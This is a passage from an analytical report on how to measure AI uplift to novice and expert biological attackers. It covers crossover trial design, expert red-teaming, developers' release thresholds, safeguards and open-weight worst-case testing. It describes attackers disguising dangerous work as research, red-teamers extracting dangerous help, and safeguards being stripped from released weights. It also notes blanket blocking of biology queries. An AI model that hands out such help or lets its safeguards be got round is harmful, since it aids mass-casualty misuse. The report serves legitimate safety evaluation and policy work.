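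Graders of written plans should not know which arm a plan came from. Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational experts score each plan, and brought in another expert when scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale.

Reporting only the best performer in each arm, on the grounds that a single capable attacker may be enough, is misleading when the arms differ in size. A larger group has more chances to include someone exceptional. Suppose that AI has no effect and that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten people will score about 71 on average, and the best of 30 about 81. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, 12 people had the model and six did not, so the best protocol would have had a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI arm even if the model had been useless. Researchers can correct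 for this by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of people from both arms and averaging each arm's best score across the draws. They can also compare the share of each arm that passes a fixed standard.

### A worked design for trained biologists

A hypothetical study could model an attacker who is a biologist with sound laboratory skills but no experience of the particular work required. It could recruit 48 people with PhDs and at least two years of laboratory practice, all of whom pass a practical test. Participants would have to find out why a routine procedure for making a harmless coloured protein keeps failing, and fix it. The researchers would prepare four versions of the procedure with different faults of equal difficulty.

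Each person spends a working week on each of the four versions, two with AI and two without. Half use AI in the first and fourth weeks, and the other half use it in the second and third. The researchers stratify assignment to these groups by score on the practical test, train everyone to use AI beforehand and keep the same model throughout. Staff who don't know whether AI was used check ten steps, each worth ten points. Time to a working result is a secondary outcome.

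If people average 40 points without AI, with a standard deviation of 20, and two scores from the same person under the same conditions correlate at 0.7, then 30% of the variance comes from luck and the task rather than from stable differences between people. Averaging two weeks with AI and two weeks without it leaves a typical chance error of about 11 points in each person's measured gain.

The main analysis would average the 48 gains and compare the gains of people who scored in the upper and lower halves of the practical test. A further analysis would look for individuals whom AI helped unusually much. If AI helped everyone equally, there would be only about a 5% chance of anyone's measured gain exceeding the group's median gain by 34 points or more, so the study could treat a gain that large as a sign of unusual benefit.

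| What the researchers want to detect | What 48 biologists would allow |
|---|---|
| An average gain, if people gain similar amounts | 80% power for a gain of about 4.4 points |
| A difference in average gain between the more and less skilled halves | 80% power for a difference of about 9 points |
| A 40-point gain in one biologist in 20, and none in the rest | About 80% power |
| A 40-point gain in one biologist in 100, and none in the rest | About 30% power |

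In the third row, one person in 20 gains 40 points, which raises the average by only two points. A two-arm trial with one task per person would need about 1,700 people per arm to detect that increase. The crossover can detect the gain with 48 people because it measures each person repeatedly and can pick out the individuals who benefit.

The calculation assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve, but laboratory work produces occasional disasters, such as a contaminated batch, that could make an ordinary person's gain look huge. Anyone who passes the 34-point mark should therefore repeat the whole exercise with four new versions. If the researchers require a gain of at least 20 points above the median the second time, someone who really gains 40 will pass about 97% of the time, and someone with no special gain about 3%.

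The pilot should measure the correlation, because if r were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the power to find the one in 20 would fall to about 60%. To check for carry-over, the researchers could compare the two groups in the first week alone, before anyone switches, but that comparison would reliably detect only an average gain of about 16 points or more.

The biologists would work a combined 192 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, their pay would be $768,000 before bonuses, repeats and laboratory costs. The study would show which biologists AI helps to diagnose laboratory failures, but not whether they could obtain dangerous material or would keep going for a year.

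### What makes such studies hard to run

METR's account of the Active Site laboratory trial is the best published guide to the effort such a study takes. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people's full attention for more than a year. Most of the costs were fixed, and adding another model for the same participants to use would have been straightforward. METR argues that money isn't the main barrier, since two widely used sets of biology test questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. People who can organise a trial are scarcer, and METR would like permanent teams that run one about every six months.

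Experts are scarce too, and a crossover design helps with that more than any other choice. It also reduces the problem of differences between experts, but it doesn't make 48 biologists representative of all biologists, let alone of the few who might attack.

A study of skilled people can create danger if it teaches them something new. A harmless proxy task avoids most of this danger if the skills it exercises are already common. Hong and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and consulted experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who also assessed the risks of publishing. The closer a task comes to a real weapon, the less researchers can publish about it, and the harder it is for outsiders to judge the result. One compromise raised in the interviews is to publish a summary and give the full methods only to vetted readers.

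Models also change while a study is running. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Since the whole AI arm got them at the same time, the comparison between arms remained fair but measured the effect of a changing set of models. Unannounced changes are worse, and one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing far more requests after an update, with no way to return to the earlier version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version for the whole study. Developers can agree to do this for their own models, and researchers can do it themselves with open-weight models, though these may be somewhat less capable.

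### What expert red-teaming adds

In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model and report what they obtain. This is quicker than a trial and can involve specialists who are too rare for a trial to recruit in large numbers. One success proves that the model can provide a certain kind of help, even if few people have the skill to extract it. Gupta and colleagues value red-teaming for such proofs and for discovering how models fail.

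Red-teaming cannot estimate uplift, because nobody observes what the same experts would have achieved without the model. An expert's questions may already contain part of the answer. Red-teaming also cannot estimate how many people would get the same help, because the experts aren't a sample of any defined group. If ten specialists fail, that is also weak evidence that an eleventh would fail.

The two methods work best in sequence. Specialists can first find the stage where a model seems most useful to them, and researchers can then build a harmless task around that stage and run a trial with a control condition. Without the first step, a trial may test a task that AI was never going to help with. One of the interviewed researchers also pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule it out on the others.

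### Can any result count against the argument?

Sceptics can object that no evidence could refute the concern about a few skilled attackers. If a study finds that novices gain nothing, people who hold this concern can say it should have tested experts. If experts gain nothing, they can say that the experts weren't motivated enough, and then that the sample missed the one person in a thousand who would have gained something.

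The objection is partly right. Any finite study could miss a rare enough exception, and each of those replies could be true. But a claim that is compatible with every result gives no reason to expect one result over another. Its defenders can avoid this problem by specifying, before they see the data, the group, the task, the size of the gain, the share of people who get it, and how far a null result would change their minds.

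Suppose they predict that at least one trained biologist in 20 will gain 40 points in the worked design. If they are right, the study has about an 80% chance of finding such a person. If AI instead helps everyone equally, the study has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Someone who gave the prediction a 50% chance of being right should lower that to about 17% after one null result and about 4% after two. Those who made the prediction could no longer dismiss the results by saying that the researchers tested the wrong people, because they had agreed on the participants beforehand.

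If the claim's defenders instead predict that one biologist in 1,000 will gain that much, the same null result leaves the claim's probability at about 49%. The claim might still matter, because one in 1,000 of the world's roughly 150,000 laboratory-trained biology PhDs is 150 people. But a trial of this size can't test it, so its defenders would have to rely on red-teaming or evidence from real cases.

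Sceptics, too, should say before the study which task would persuade them. Otherwise, after a positive result, they could object that the proxy task was too easy or that a real attacker would have had no laboratory.

Some studies already do parts of this. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and their analysis plan before learning who had used AI. The forecasters' predictions were also on record, so nobody who forecast too high could later claim to have expected the result. METR found the recorded predictions very useful as a reference point. Gupta and colleagues set their thresholds before collecting data, but they chose some of them in discussion with experts, and a threshold fixed in advance can still be wrong.

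*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also offers a standard form for stating a result. It includes the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the period, and a note that broader claims need further evidence. In that form, the 2025 trial found that access to mid-2025 models had no clear effect on whether novices completed three laboratory tasks in eight weeks, compared with having only the internet. This wording makes clear that the result is about novices, so neither side could honestly present it as a finding about trained biologists.

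## How release decisions treat novices and experts

Developers rarely have a trial like the worked design when they decide whether to release a model. They work from written tests, a few exercises with experts, and a policy that sets out which findings call for stronger safeguards. Each biological threshold in these policies describes an attacker, so developers have partly chosen between novices and experts before testing starts.

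Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for models that help people who have modest training or resources. Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for models that help with new kinds of weapon. As worded, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's thresholds cover a model that helps trained biologists make a known agent but does little for anyone else.

### The attacker in each threshold

The current levels come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

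| Level | Attacker | Help that counts | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming and security for the model's weights |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist in designing and using a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
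| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Safeguards before external release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working without people | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
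| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before external release |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | The same, plus stronger security and a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe |

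OpenAI calls its High-level attackers novices, but they know more science than the word suggests. They are more like the students in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and the STEM graduates in Righetti's model than the general public.

Anthropic's threshold considers a well-resourced team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To reach the threshold, a model must let such a team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists, and the resulting weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Because the threshold concerns replacing a specialist, a model could fall short of it and still help a team that already employs one work much faster.

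Anthropic has changed how it describes the strongest attackers it considers. A threshold it added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the threat that concerns it.

Google's framework sorts attackers by resources instead of training, so a virologist and a science graduate who each work alone fall into the same group. The framework has no separate level for experts or states. Google assumes that actors with low to medium resources would probably get the most uplift.

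The companies also measure help against different baselines. For its High level, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Google compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's example for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, small improvements from one release to the next still add up. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models already offer, so earlier releases can still make a new model look safer.

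### The same evidence, different verdicts

The four hypothetical findings below show how much the verdict depends on the attacker. Each verdict is an interpretation of the published wording, which a company might apply differently.

| Finding | Crosses CB-1 or High? | Crosses CB-2 or Critical? | Crosses Google's critical level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM graduates become much better at making a known agent, and experts gain nothing | Yes | No | Yes, if the added harm is severe |
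| Biologists with PhDs become twice as likely to succeed with a known agent, and STEM graduates gain nothing | No | No | Yes, if the added harm is severe |
| A funded team without a leading specialist can design and use a new agent | Not on this evidence alone | Yes | Unclear, because "medium resourced" has no figure attached |
| A state programme that already has leading specialists works twice as fast | No | Probably not | No |

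In Righetti's model, doubling the PhDs' laboratory success rate adds as much risk as raising the STEM graduates' rate from 1% to about 4.75%. That nearly fivefold improvement would probably count as significant help to novices. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore reach opposite verdicts on two AI models that add the same risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. It puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest tier, along with models that offer little more than a search engine. That placement makes sense only if experts can already do the work, and Righetti estimates that most of them can't.

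The gap matters less for the leading closed models because they have already reached the novice thresholds, and the resulting safeguards apply to everyone who uses the public version. The danger is greater with a model just below a novice threshold, because a developer could release it without those safeguards even if it already helped trained biologists considerably.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a partial remedy that would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes bottlenecks. These levels could capture a model's help to a biologist who fails at one stage, which a test of the whole project might miss. They could also cause false alarms, because removing one obstacle adds little risk if a harder one remains.

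### When the evidence is unclear

A threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases, because trials can easily miss an effect large enough to matter. Detecting a rise from 1% to 4.75% with 80% power would take about 310 people per arm, four times as many as in Hong and colleagues' trial. A developer that treated the threshold as crossed only after a statistically significant result could release a model well past it.

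OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get from the model. In August 2026, for example, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

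Developers lose more from a false alarm at a higher threshold. At OpenAI's High level, a false alarm leads to unnecessary filters and security, but at its Critical level it could stop the development of a valuable model. This gives developers a commercial reason to demand stronger evidence about experts than about novices, although experts are harder to study.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for non-novel weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. These decisions are compatible because a model can guide a science graduate through known work without being able to replace a leading weapons designer.

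The judgment about novel weapons was already difficult for earlier models. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

So in Anthropic's view, a model can give strong attackers significant uplift without crossing the threshold for such attackers. The finding about Mythos 5 might have been enough to cross the March 2025 threshold, which covered uplift to state programmes, but it is hard to be sure because neither "significant" nor "substantial" is defined numerically.

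The evidence about novel weapons comes largely from experts trying to use the models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that most of the case for the model's risk determination rested on its failures in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model did not provide the strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance that a leading specialist would. The newest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold that MCNAIR knew of was from May 2026.

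Expert red-teaming is better for testing a threshold about replacing specialists than one about uplift, because researchers can compare the model's advice with a specialist's without a control arm. But the exercises with biologists described earlier involved a handful of pairs working for up to 16 hours, whereas the well-resourced team Anthropic describes could spend months and millions of dollars. The pairs' failures show that the model's expertise is not easy to obtain, though they are weaker evidence that a persistent team couldn't obtain it.

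In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic acknowledged a related weakness in October 2024, when it wrote that its techniques could not confidently predict how much further a model could improve before reaching a threshold, and that it was relying on fairly smooth progress. Google's "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, also work best if abilities grow gradually.

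Success can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Anthropic's virus-protocol test had 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. If a model avoids each error independently, its chance of a flawless protocol changes as follows:

| Chance of avoiding each error | Average number of errors | Chance of a flawless protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 2% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 15% |
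| 97% | 0.5 | 58% |

A developer that recorded only flawless protocols would see almost no successes until a model suddenly produced one. Counting the errors in each protocol would give earlier warning. But no scoring method would give early warning if the skill itself jumped from one model to the next, as could happen with a skill as hard to measure as strategic judgment. Testing the new model before release might still reveal the jump, but it would leave the developer little time to prepare safeguards.

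### Safeguards against skilled users

Developers can respond to the risk from expert attackers before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it worried that sophisticated attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which AI could accelerate.

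OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a different approach. By default, the company's models would give high-level insights that help experts but withhold the detail a novice would need for misuse. That protects best against people who cannot fill in the detail themselves. A high-level answer might be enough for a trained attacker who lacks only an idea or a diagnosis. OpenAI also monitors use of its models. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI named both novice uplift and "expert enhancement" as ways people could misuse ChatGPT Agent, which it classed as High in biology.

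Another option is to offer different users different versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google also gives trusted researchers and governments restricted access to some models. In July 2026 Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told Axios that the company's models had not reached a critical level.

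Vetting keeps out most novices but is less effective against skilled insiders. A check of employers and credentials might well have approved Bruce Ivins, the army microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. A developer that vets its users therefore still needs to monitor how they use the model.

Anthropic recommends that once models cross the threshold for novel weapons, the industry should make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to bypass safeguards reliably or cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. But it says it cannot commit to this standard alone, because competitors might continue with weaker protections.

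### When a release cannot be reversed

All these safeguards work only while the developer controls access. A company that runs a closed model can quickly tighten a filter or close an account. Once it publishes the weights, people can keep their own copies, and the company can't recall those copies or add safeguards to them. Google warns that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards a model already has. Google also allows for open release of a model that has reached a critical level, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

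Skilled users gain most at first from the freedom to adapt a model, because they can retrain it or build specialised tools around it. Novices may benefit later, because one capable person can share an adapted version that others can use without knowing how to adapt a model. A study in which novices used only the original version could miss both effects.

Open release also changes when evidence is useful. METR proposes trials every six months to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. METR limits the proposal to releases that can be meaningfully reversed, so it would not apply to open weights. It also would not apply where the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far off.

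Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, roughly as in Righetti's AI scenario, and the developer learns this from a trial nine months after release. If the model is closed and the developer then removes all the extra risk, the release adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. If the weights are public and the higher rate lasts ten years, the release adds about eight points.

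The difference between open and closed releases would be smaller if governments improved their defences, or if another open-weight model already offered the same help. Someone could also steal closed weights. But a developer that plans an open release needs its evidence about skilled users before the release, and it has to allow for tools and techniques that don't exist yet.

### Testing the worst case

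Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst that could follow from release, rather than how much the original model would help a typical user. Its researchers acted as a well-resourced attacker might and made the larger model as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

The adapted model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. The adapted model might have offered slightly more biological capability than other open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to the decision to release.

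This was a better test for open weights than one that left all the safeguards in place. But OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker when adapting the model and judged the result against a threshold about novices. The comparison with o3 doesn't settle whether the model could help trained people, since o3 had outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions. A model somewhat weaker than o3 might still be useful to a biologist with one gap in their knowledge.

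OpenAI's researchers also tested what the model could do, not how much it improved people's performance. Their result is only an estimate of the worst case, because attackers can keep working on the weights for years with methods that nobody had in 2025. The comparison with existing open-weight models also depends on a baseline that changes as new models are released.

Other developers of open-weight models have published less about this kind of attacker. In 2024 Meta reported an uplift study of Llama 3 in which pairs of people planned hypothetical chemical or biological attacks. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. Meta found no significant uplift, but neither group represented leading experts or people who had spent months adapting the model. In its documentation for Llama 4, Meta mentions testing whether the model could help with such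 weapons but gives no figures. The Chinese developer DeepSeek appears to have published no biological threat results by mid-2026.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance lets developers choose which attackers to consider. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises them to describe who might misuse a model and how, so that they can test for those threats. A developer could follow this advice by profiling a student, a virologist and a state laboratory, or by profiling only the student.

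The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both sides of the dispute more directly. It includes the risks that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors and that it significantly increases the impact they can achieve, which roughly match Sandbrink's distinction between spreading skills and raising the ceiling of harm. Signatories also agree to draw out a model's abilities as effectively as the relevant attackers could, so they can't rely only on tests with inexperienced users when the threat is a skilled team.

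OpenAI uses almost the same definition of the risk in the framework it wrote for European and Californian rules. That framework includes foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, whereas OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* covers death or grave injury to thousands of people. The lower threshold brings in simpler attacks, including some of the chemical attacks that Hersman and Nelson think developers neglect.

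But the two higher biological tiers are the same as in the older framework. A model that helps only trained attackers with known agents therefore stays in the lowest tier, even though such help fits the broad definition of the risk.
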